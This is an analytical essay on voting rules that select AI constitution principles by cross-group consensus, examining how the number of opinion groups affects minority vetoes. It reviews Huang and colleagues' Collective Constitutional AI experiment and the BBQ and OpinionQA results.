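If a central process like this one uses opinion groups, somebody has to decide how small a group can be and still block a principle. The options range from a single group containing the whole public, where a pass mark of 0.72 means 72% overall support, to one group per participant, where a single objector can block any principle. The latter is the unanimity rule that Buchanan and Tullock discussed. Calhoun, with his "few great and prominent interests", stayed closer to a single group. Protecting 30 people out of 1,000 requires dividing the public more finely, which moves the rule towards unanimity.

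Konya and colleagues describe the minimum rule as treating population groups like individuals, so every extra group must also consent. The next table applies the rule to 1,000 people in equal groups, with a pass mark of 0.72. The last column is for a principle that 800 people support and 200 oppose, where the objectors have nothing in common and fall into the groups at random.

| Number of groups | People in each | Fewest objectors who can block | Chance that the principle passes |
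|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 281 | 100% |
| 2 | 500 | 141 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 200 | 57 | Over 99% |
| 20 | 50 | 15 | About 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Zero |

With 20 groups, the 30 could block a principle if they were all in the same group. But a principle with 80% support and no organised opposition would fail about three times out of four. A good clustering algorithm would do better than this random division, because it could separate the 30 without dividing everyone else. But each real group it found would add another veto, so few principles would pass if the public had many real disagreements.

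Principles on controversial topics would probably be lost this way more often than others. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, studied 70 million links shared on Facebook and found that a simple bridging ranking could improve the quality of the websites at the top but also push down links about controversial topics. In a constitution, those may be the topics on which a minority most needs a rule.

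*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not score significantly better on the minimum rule in four Polis datasets. This is mildly reassuring, because a strict rule could favour vague statements that each group can read in its own way. But the test used only two opposing groups, and vagueness might help more when a statement has to satisfy ten.

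### Why the product falls as groups are added

Another problem with the product rule is that its score depends directly on the number of groups. If 90% of each group agrees with a principle, the score is 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four. With a pass mark of 0.72, that principle would pass with three groups and fail with four, even though the level of agreement is the same.

| Groups | Product if every group agrees at 90% | Agreement every group needs for a product of 0.72 |
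|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 84.9% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 89.6% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92.1% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 93.6% |

This part of the problem is an artefact of multiplication. With $K$ groups, a developer can remove it by taking the $K$th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_g p_{g,s}\right)^{1/K}.$$

If every group agrees at 90%, the geometric mean is 0.90 however many groups there are. With two groups, a pass mark of 0.849 is equivalent to the old 0.72.

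Taking the root doesn't change how statements rank within one vote, because every statement is scored across the same number of groups. The artefact therefore matters only if a developer fixes the pass mark independently of the vote. Huang and colleagues instead set their pass mark so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's standard one. A developer who copied their effective pass mark into a vote with four groups would apply a much stricter test than they did.

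The geometric mean also weakens each group's veto as the number of groups grows. If every other group is unanimous, the last group must reach 72% agreement when there are two groups, but only 44% when there are five. Splitting a group that supports a statement can therefore make the statement pass. If A agrees at 95% and B at 70%, the geometric mean is 0.815 and the statement fails. If the algorithm splits A into two groups that each agree at 95%, the mean rises to 0.858 and the statement passes, although nobody has changed their vote.

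Weighting the groups by size prevents this, because A has the same total weight whether or not the algorithm splits it. But it also takes away most of small groups' power. As a separate group, the 30 could pull the product down to about 0.03, but in a weighted geometric mean they count for only 3% of the total, so the score is about 0.857 and the principle passes.

The minimum rule doesn't have the multiplication artefact, but dividing the public more finely can still make it stricter. A group's agreement rate is the weighted average of the rates in its parts, so if a group splits, at least one part must agree at the old rate or below. Splitting a group can therefore lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose A and B both agree at 85%, and the algorithm splits B into four groups of 100 with rates of 70%, 90%, 90% and 90%. The minimum falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and 30 objectors in one small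 group have blocked the principle. Any change to the formula that removed this effect would also remove the veto, because the effect is what gives a newly detected group its power.

Polis usually reports two groups, so organisers may not notice how much depends on the number. With two groups, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, the minimum and the product track each other closely in practice. But when Gelauff clustered the final votes again, the number of groups often rose. Going from two groups to three raises the agreement that the product rule requires of every group from about 85% to 90%.

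Blair and colleagues calculated group-aware consensus for 371 statements from a Polis conversation called BG2050. When they used the groups that Polis had exported, they reproduced its scores almost exactly. When they ran their own k-means clustering on the same votes, the two rankings were still broadly similar, but one statement's score changed by 0.565, enough to lower a score of 0.80 to below 0.24.

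### Averaging over many divisions

One response is to avoid choosing groups at all, as Chooi and colleagues do with a guarantee that covers every subset of voters. Community Notes has no groups either, but it models disagreement along a single dimension, so it can miss a minority that differs from everyone else in some other way.

Blair and colleagues keep the idea of groups but use many divisions instead of one. Every statement already divides the public into people who approve of it and people who don't. To score a statement $x$, they take another statement $y$, measure the support for $x$ on each side of the division that $y$ creates, and combine the two rates into a score. They repeat this for every statement and take the average:

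$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} b\left(a_{x|y},\, a_{x|\bar{y}};\, w_y\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of statements, $a_{x|y}$ is the share of $y$'s approvers who approve of $x$, $a_{x|\bar{y}}$ is the share of everyone else who approves of $x$, and $w_y$ is the share of the public that approves of $y$. The function $b$ combines $a_{x|y}$ and $a_{x|\bar{y}}$, for example by taking their product or minimum. Blair and colleagues call any measure of this form a mean split function.

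Their smallest example has six voters. The first four approve of $x$, and the first and fifth approve of $y$. If the voters are divided by whether they approve of $y$, the approval rate for $x$ is 1/2 among the two who do and 3/4 among the four who don't. For this division, the product of the rates gives $x$ a score of 3/8, and the minimum gives it 1/2.

Blair and colleagues prove that a measure must have this form if it meets three conditions:

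- **Additivity:** if organisers combine two lists of statements, the score of $x$ is the average of its scores on the separate lists, weighted by their length.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which voter cast which set of votes.
- **Homogeneity:** copying every voter the same number of times leaves the score unchanged.

The second and third conditions are hard to object to. A supporter of group vetoes would reject additivity, because it forces the measure to be an average. Under a veto, one group's rejection outweighs any amount of support elsewhere, whereas an average lets good results on other divisions make up for that rejection.

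### Two ways to score a division

The choice of $b$ depends on what counts as an even spread of support. In the earlier example with groups of 70 and 30, the product favoured support from equal numbers of people in each group, while the minimum favoured support from equal shares of each group. Blair and colleagues call the first ideal "connectivity", because equal numbers create the most pairs of approvers from opposite sides. They call the second "proportionality".

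**Pairwise disagreement.** The product of the two sides' approval rates needs adjusting before it can be averaged over divisions of different sizes. Suppose 30 people on each side of a division approve of a statement. The product is 0.43 if the sides have 70 and 30 members, and 0.36 if they have 50 each. The number of approvers on each side is the same in both cases, but the product is higher when all 40 objectors are on one side.

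Blair and colleagues note that this conflicts with the work on veto power by Moulin and others, which treats a large, united group of dissatisfied people as a reason to reject something. They don't try to settle the dispute. Instead they require that the score depend only on how many people approve on each side, not on where the objectors are. They add two more conditions: for a given pair of group sizes, the score should rank statements as the product does, and halving both approval rates should cut the score to a quarter. Apart from a constant multiplier, only one formula meets all three:

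$$b_{PD} = 4\,w(1-w)\,a_1a_2.$$

Both divisions in the example now score 0.36. Averaged over all statements, the measure is proportional to the total disagreement among the people who approve of $x$, summed over every pair of them. A pair who vote differently on 30 of 100 statements adds three times as much to that total as a pair who differ on 10.

Dong and colleagues object that an approval count doesn't show whether disapproval is mild and scattered or the strong objection of a united minority. Pairwise disagreement has the same weakness because it measures only how much the approvers differ, not what the objectors have in common.

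**The p-mean.** The second family follows the proportional ideal:

$$b_p = \left(w\,a_1^{\,p} + (1-w)\,a_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

The parameter $p$ sets how much the less favourable side matters. At $p=1$ the formula gives ordinary overall support. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the size-weighted geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum.

This family also follows from three conditions, again apart from a constant multiplier. The score must come from applying some function to each of the two rates, averaging the results weighted by group size, and then reversing the function. Multiplying both rates by the same number must multiply the score by that number. For a given level of overall support, the score must be highest when both sides approve at the same rate. If the formula must also rank statements exactly as the minimum does, and give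 a score of 0.6 when both sides approve at 60%, only the minimum remains.

### Tests on elections and a Polis conversation

Blair and colleagues compared pairwise disagreement, the p-mean (using the minimum) and group-aware consensus on approval votes from two French presidential elections, where voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates in 2002, and 2,836 voters and 12 candidates in 2007.

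In 2007, 47% of the voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, the highest share among the p-mean's top five candidates. Both new measures ranked him first. Group-aware consensus ranked him 11th out of 12 and put Arlette Laguiller first, although she had only 43% approval and her approvers disagreed with each other less than Bayrou's did. Blair and colleagues attribute this failure to find common ground to the particular clusters the algorithm happened to find.

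The 2002 results were less one-sided. The p-mean and group-aware consensus both selected Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% approval and diverse support. Pairwise disagreement selected Lionel Jospin, who had 40% approval but less diverse support. On three smaller datasets of 60 to 82 voters each, the three measures largely agreed.

Blair and colleagues then deleted votes at random, 20 times at each level of missing data, and compared the new rankings with those from the complete votes. The rankings from pairwise disagreement and the p-mean stayed close to the originals. Group-aware consensus became noticeably less reliable once more than half the votes were missing. When they simulated how Polis selects statements for people to vote on, the group-aware rankings tended to run opposite to the originals at high levels of missing data. In the public Polis datasets they examined, the median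 conversation had only 15.5% of the possible votes.

This experiment may exaggerate the problem. The researchers followed Polis in leaving out voters with fewer than seven votes. With 15.5% of the votes kept, each person would have about two votes on the 12 candidates, and only two or three of the 2,836 voters would be expected to reach seven. If the researchers applied the filter after deleting votes, as their description suggests, almost no voters were left to cluster. In a real conversation with 128 statements, the same percentage gives each person about 20 votes. The experiment also tests only whether a measure's ranking stays the same as votes are removed, which doesn't show that the measure protects anyone.

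The last test used a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters, 54 statements and 15.7% of the possible votes.

| Measure | Subject of the top statement | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | The policy is a good but imperfect start on income inequality | 72% |
| p-mean (minimum) | Businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Group-aware consensus | Customers will have to pay more and may spend less | 59% |

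The option chosen by the p-mean had more approvers and more disagreement than the one chosen by group-aware consensus. But nobody knows how the missing votes would have gone, so Blair and colleagues treat this case as descriptive.

### What the 30 would gain

Averaging over divisions gives a minority some influence even if no algorithm has identified it as a group. Suppose again that the 30 all oppose a principle that 922 of the 1,000 participants support. Of 100 other statements, four divide the 30 from everyone else. Answers to the remaining 96 are unrelated to membership of the 30 or support for the principle, so about 92.2% of the people on each side of those divisions support the principle.

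Under the minimum, each of the 96 unrelated divisions gives a score of 0.922. Each of the other four gives zero, because nobody among the 30 supports the principle. The average is

$$0.96 \times 0.922 + 0.04 \times 0 = 0.885.$$

The 30 lower the score by less than 0.04, and the principle still passes easily. The next table gives the scores for other numbers of statements. Blair and colleagues don't propose a pass mark, so the old one, 0.72, is included only for comparison.

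| Statements, out of 100, that set the 30 apart | Average of the minimum | Average of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.816 |
| 16 | 0.774 | 0.714 |
| 22 | 0.719 | 0.663 |

The 30 would have a veto only if about a sixth to a fifth of all the statements set them apart. Pairwise disagreement gives them even less influence, because it puts little weight on very uneven divisions. If the 96 unrelated statements divide the public 60 to 40, the principle scores about 0.783, compared with 0.787 if the 78 objectors had nothing in common.

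Larger groups lose power too. Suppose 40 of the 100 statements divide A from B and the rest are unrelated to that division. If A is unanimous and the formula is the minimum, B would need 176 objectors to block a principle instead of 113. Averaging therefore reduces deadlock mainly by weakening everyone's veto.

A group's influence now depends on how many statements set it apart, and its size hardly matters under the minimum. If the 30 added 20 more statements that divided them from everyone else, 24 of the 120 statements would divide them this way, and the average product would fall to 0.68, which would block the principle. Any small group could try the same tactic, and a moderator could undo it by rejecting the statements. Blair and colleagues expect contentious subjects to attract more statements, but a subject that matters greatly to 30 people may attract only a few. They suggest that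 moderators or a language model could give less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements. This would help against deliberate flooding, but whoever set the weights would also decide how much each minority counts.

Missing votes make small minorities harder to measure. If everyone votes on a random seventh of the statements, an average of only 0.6 of the 30 will have voted on both the principle and a particular statement that sets them apart. More than half the time, none of them will have, so their support can't be estimated. Blair and colleagues prove that their estimates become accurate with enough participants, but the number their formula requires rises steeply as the smaller side of a division shrinks. Even if every side contained at least a seventh of the public, a vote on 275 statements would need about 2.7 billion participants for 95% confidence that a pairwise disagreement score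 was within 0.1 of its true value. They acknowledge that these worst-case numbers may be unrealistic and rely on their experiments instead. The averages can be stable in practice because each division has little effect on them, which is also why the 30 gain so little.

A developer who wanted to restore the veto could use the lowest score from any division instead of the average. But then, if only three people rejected a statement, they would form a group with a veto. To prevent this, the developer would have to ignore divisions with fewer than some minimum number of people on either side, and choosing that minimum means deciding again how small a group should count.

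### What evidence would settle the question

There is little evidence so far on the right number of groups. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes a stronger version of bridging that requires support from more than two viewpoints, but cautions that the evidence for using diverse approval as a sign of bridging is limited in general. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) reports finding no systematic comparison between bridging algorithms and other methods on proportional representation, coverage or diversity.

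A useful experiment would begin with a vote in which nearly everyone judges every statement. The conversations with short lists in Gelauff's collection show that this is possible. Participants would also say whether they belonged to various minorities, but the organisers would keep those answers out of the clustering. Researchers could then apply each rule to the same votes with every number of groups from one to 20, and add the mean split measures for comparison. For each version, they would count the harmful principles that passed and the useful ones that failed.

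The researchers would need more than votes to judge which principles were harmful. They could ask people in each minority to explain their objections, as the former prisoners did about parole officers, and then have them try models trained on the different lists. If people who had objected to a principle found that it made no difference to the model's answers, a veto over it would have given them very little protection.

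Researchers could also check whether the groups were real by forming them from half of the statements and seeing whether their members voted alike on the other half. Groups that failed this test would be poor candidates for a veto, whatever their size. A real minority might also fail if its members agreed on only a few statements, so researchers would have to compare the results with what participants had said about themselves.

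These experiments could measure the trade-off, but a developer would still have to decide how much worse it is to adopt a harmful principle than to lose a useful one. If going from two groups to five kept out three harmful principles but also ten useful ones, the finer division would be better only if adopting a harmful principle did more than about 3.3 times as much damage as losing a useful one.

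## What the rule did when it chose principles for a language model

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran the only known experiment in training a language model on principles selected by a cross-group consensus rule. They published it in 2024. The models are old now, but the experiment is still the most direct evidence on whether protections for minorities survive such a rule in practice.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults and balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. Participants had to say they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. In the pilot, which lacked this screen, participants had submitted a lot of spam and off-topic text. Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans already knew of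 ChatGPT in March 2023. But the screen required much more than knowing of ChatGPT, so any minority with less exposure to AI would probably have had a smaller share of the votes than of the population.

The participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive statements, and requests that new principles could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They also rewrote some clumsy statements to avoid deleting them. In their 2023 announcement, the organisers gave the example of a deleted statement that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record".

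That deletion protected a minority, but it did not result from the voting rule. The moderators had already removed the most openly hostile statements, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a group veto would have blocked such statements.

### A pass mark taken from the developer's own list

Participants cast 38,252 votes, and Polis's standard method divided the participants into two opinion groups. Each statement's score for group-aware consensus was the product of the two groups' agreement rates. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The pass mark was 0.723, above the median, so more than half of the statements failed.

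Huang and colleagues set the pass mark to make the public's list as long as Anthropic's, rather than basing it on a theory of how much consent a principle needs. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic had written itself, which they called the Standard constitution. They then split the public's statements into distinct ideas and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. They matched the lengths because they did not know how well their training method would work on a list of a different length. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point, and that they could have kept every statement and used the higher-scoring ones more often in training.

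If Anthropic had written a longer constitution, more of the public's statements would have passed. For two groups that agree equally, the pass mark requires about 85% support. That level makes sense only if each objector has about 5.7 times as much at stake as each supporter, but nobody in the experiment judged that this was so.

The pass mark was demanding enough to exclude statements that few people opposed. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive each statement was with a polarisation index:

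$$PI = 1 - \left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{total}}} - \frac{n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|.$$

It is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25. An adjusted version, which multiplies the index by the share of votes that were not passes, had a median of 0.23. A statement with both of these values would have about 8% passes, 8.5% disagreement and 83.5% agreement. If the two groups voted alike, its score would be

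$$0.835^2 \approx 0.70,$$

which is also the median score. Leaving out the passes would raise the score to about 0.82. The medians need not all belong to the same statement, but they suggest that a typical statement failed with more than 80% support, and that unsure voters could make the difference. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements drew the most passes, although they published the data for others to do so.

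Chance probably also affected the results. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, or about 70 from each group if the groups were the same size. If 85% of each group agreed with a statement, sampling error alone could move its score up or down by about 0.10. Many statements scored close to the pass mark, so a different thousand people with the same range of opinions might have produced a noticeably different list.

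### Which statements about minorities became principles

After merging similar statements, Huang and colleagues had 75 principles, which appear beside Anthropic's own 58 in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. Seven of the 75 deal directly with discrimination, bigotry or the treatment of particular groups. They favour answers that:

- accommodate people with disabilities
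- respect human rights and protection against discrimination
- accept people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds
- avoid racism, sexism and discrimination by race or "sexual preference"
- avoid encouraging hatred or bigotry
- treat everyone equally well
- avoid hate speech and harmful ideologies.

Some of these began among the organisers' 21 seed statements. The next table follows several statements about minorities through the process.

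| Statement | Who proposed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Respect human rights, including protection against discrimination | Organisers, from Anthropic's list | Became a principle |
| Act in accordance with universal human equality | Organisers, from Anthropic's list | Became a principle after merging |
| Do not say racist or sexist things | Organisers | Became a principle after merging |
| Be accessible to people with disabilities | Participants, in three versions | Became one principle |
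| Be respectful of non-Western perspectives | Organisers, from Anthropic's list | Did not become a principle |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | Organisers | Did not become a principle |
| Address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | Organisers | Did not become a principle |
| Do not train AI with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion | Participants | Failed through low overall agreement |

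Statements that promised everybody the same treatment did well, while most of those that asked for special attention to one group did not, with disability the exception. This may be because an accessible answer takes almost nothing away from other users, whereas "prioritise" implies that somebody else comes second. The organisers had also tagged the three unsuccessful seed statements, along with five others, as potentially controversial. None of the eight became a principle in its original form, though one about conspiracy theories is similar to a principle on the final list.

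Huang and colleagues list the statement against diversity, equity and inclusion among those with low overall agreement, so a simple majority might well have rejected it even without the group veto. They give only two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. A minority that depends on individual rights could be glad that the first one failed, but without the votes we can't tell whether majority rule would have adopted it.

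Some of the successful principles could cause harm that the voters did not foresee. One favours the most law-abiding answer. Most Americans would probably find this harmless, but it could make a model less willing to help a gay user in a country that punishes homosexuality. That user would not have had a vote, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the principles govern the model even when the person using it disagrees with them.

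### The statement on marginalised communities

The seed statement that the AI "should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" is the clearest test of whether a group veto can keep out a principle meant to help minorities. No version of it appears among the 75 principles or in the appendix that explains which statements the researchers merged, so it almost certainly scored below 0.723.

This does not prove that one group blocked it. One group may have vetoed a statement that the other strongly supported, or small reservations in both groups may have added up. Or only about half of each group may have agreed, in which case the statement might also have failed under majority rule.

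Huang and colleagues do not state in the text or appendix which of these happened. A short calculation from their published data, counting each group's agreements with this statement, would show which. Until someone reports the result, the case shows that a protective statement can fail under the rule, but not that a majority group used its veto against a minority.

Even the votes of the two groups would not show what marginalised people wanted. The researchers did not break down the results by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that their participants spoke for whole communities. They add that such a breakdown could be very useful for checking whether marginalised voices were adequately represented.

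### What the public list gained and lost

Anthropic's own constitution is the best available indication of what the model would have followed without a vote. Huang and colleagues estimate that the two constitutions share about half of their ideas. Some of the differences helped minorities and others hurt them.

| Subject | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| People with disabilities | One principle | None specifically about them |
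| People from non-Western or less industrialised societies | None | Four principles |
| Stereotypes and microaggressions | None that names them | One principle |
| Freedom of religion and conscience | None that names it | One principle |

The rule chose a principle for disabled people that Anthropic's staff had not included. It left out four of the staff's principles for people outside the West, perhaps unsurprisingly, since all the voters lived in the United States. The seed statement that would have kept some of that protection did not pass.

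Merging similar statements also affected how much each principle counted. If every principle is equally likely to come up in training, the one about disability accounts for one draw in 75, or 1.3%. The four overlapping principles about non-Western people account for about 7% of the draws from Anthropic's list, because nobody merged them. Huang and colleagues merged the public's statements so that an idea would not gain extra weight because several people had submitted it. They were unsure this was right, since keeping the duplicates would have reflected majority opinion better.

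Some principles also conflict. The model should go along with conversations "without filter" under one principle, but avoid bigotry and hate speech under others. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve. A principle that both groups support may therefore give a minority little protection when it conflicts with another.

### How the trained models behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the Standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The two models performed almost identically on general tests.

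| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo is a scoring system based on head-to-head comparisons. Under the usual formula, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons, so raters found the Standard model only slightly more harmless. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely significant in the paper, but had reported no significant difference in their announcement.

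The result most relevant to minorities comes from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. For example, a question might mention a disabled and a non-disabled employee, then ask which one was bad at the job. A good answer would be that there is no way to tell. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The improvement was greatest for disability and physical appearance.

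This is encouraging, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain the result for disability. But no principle mentions physical appearance, where the improvement was also large, and bias by nationality fell even though the four principles about non-Western people were gone. The improvements may have a more general cause. Under the public constitution, the model should ask for clarification when unsure and not give information without high confidence, and both habits would help on questions that can't be answered from the text.

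The researchers called the difference "clear but small". They trained only one model on each constitution, so chance in training could explain part of it. A lower BBQ score also does not mean that a model meets a minority's particular needs. A model could avoid every stereotype about blind people and still answer them with pictures, or treat former prisoners respectfully and still send them to their parole officers.

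**Political opinions.** A second benchmark, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans who hold different political views. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and the new constitution did not measurably change this difference.

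Huang and colleagues think the overall drop occurred because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, which survey respondents seldom do. Its constitution repeatedly asks for impartiality, so the participants may have wanted this. The result shows that a model trained on the public's principles need not sound more like the public. It gives almost no information about minority protection, because it compares political groups and the drop was similar for all of them.

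None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The researchers tried some prompts by hand and found signs that it did. For instance, the Public model refused to tell a very scary story, in line with a principle that favours the least scary answer.

When the researchers asked each model whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered falsely that it was learning continuously, while the Standard model correctly answered that new experiences did not change it. Huang and colleagues link the false answer to a sensible-sounding principle about learning from mistakes. Participants had voted on the principles without seeing examples of how a model might apply them, so a minority could easily have approved a principle that later worked against its interests.

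A protective principle may also have had little effect during training. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts for both models, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have had nothing to do with those prompts. If two answers are equally accessible to a disabled user, a principle about accessibility gives no reason to prefer either. So if disabled participants proposed that principle, winning the vote on it might have changed the model very little.

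### Why the results cannot isolate the rule

In its announcement, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called the experiment a success because the Public model was less biased than the baseline and performed as well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly says the results point towards a more democratic kind of AI alignment. The results do support the claim that public input can shape a model without making it less capable.

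The comparison cannot show that group-aware consensus caused the lower bias, because no third model used principles chosen from the same votes by a different rule. The two constitutions also differed in who wrote them, which subjects they covered, how they were worded and how often they repeated an idea. The public list might have reduced bias just as much if its statements had been chosen by simple popularity.

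This is a real possibility because different rules will often select the same statements when most statements have the support of both groups. The rule was designed for conflict, but there was relatively little here, partly because the moderators had removed the hateful statements.

Later work has not filled the gap. The Collective Intelligence Project used group-aware consensus again for its community models, but it did not train new models. Its account does not compare the rule with another selection rule or report any measurements of bias.

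Anthropic has also moved away from the kind of list the public voted on. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the company wants its model Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well in all circumstances. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a commentary published soon afterwards, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces this document and "can rewrite it tomorrow". Anthropic had the same power in the 2023 experiment, where the participants' vetoes lasted only as long as the company chose to respect them.

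### Rescoring the same votes

Researchers could learn much more from the 2023 votes without recruiting new participants. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, Polis exports a table of each participant's votes and assigned group. Huang and colleagues also published their data and calculations. A reanalysis could first reproduce the original selection, then apply the minimum rule, plain majority support, and group-aware consensus with three, four and five groups.

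A fair comparison would require lists of the same length. At least 138 of the 275 statements scored about 0.70 or more, so at least 70% of each group agreed with them. All of these would pass a bare majority, so majority rule would produce a longer list than the original only because its pass mark is lower. Researchers could avoid this by ranking the statements under each rule and stopping at 95 ideas, as Huang and colleagues did. This would also prevent the product rule from becoming stricter just because there were more groups.

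*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that a ranking by overall support can leave out everything a 49% minority wants. The reanalysis would show whether anything like this would have happened in 2023, or whether the two groups agreed so often that majority rule would have served both.

Researchers should pay particular attention to the statements about minorities. If the principle about disability passes under group-aware consensus but not majority support, that would be evidence that the rule helped to secure a protection. If the statement about marginalised communities passes only under majority support, group-aware consensus excluded a principle intended for them. If the same statements pass under every rule, the choice of rule made little difference to minorities in this vote. Because many scores were close to the pass mark, researchers should also repeat the selection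 on random resamples of the participants and report how often each statement passes.

This would still leave open who benefited, since the votes do not show which participants were disabled or belonged to a racial minority. It also would not show whether the different lists lead to different answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's open-source code makes that fairly easy to test, because it applies a constitution to an existing model without retraining it. Researchers could give the same model each list in turn, ask it questions that matter to blind people or former prisoners, and have people from those communities judge the answers without knowing which list produced them.
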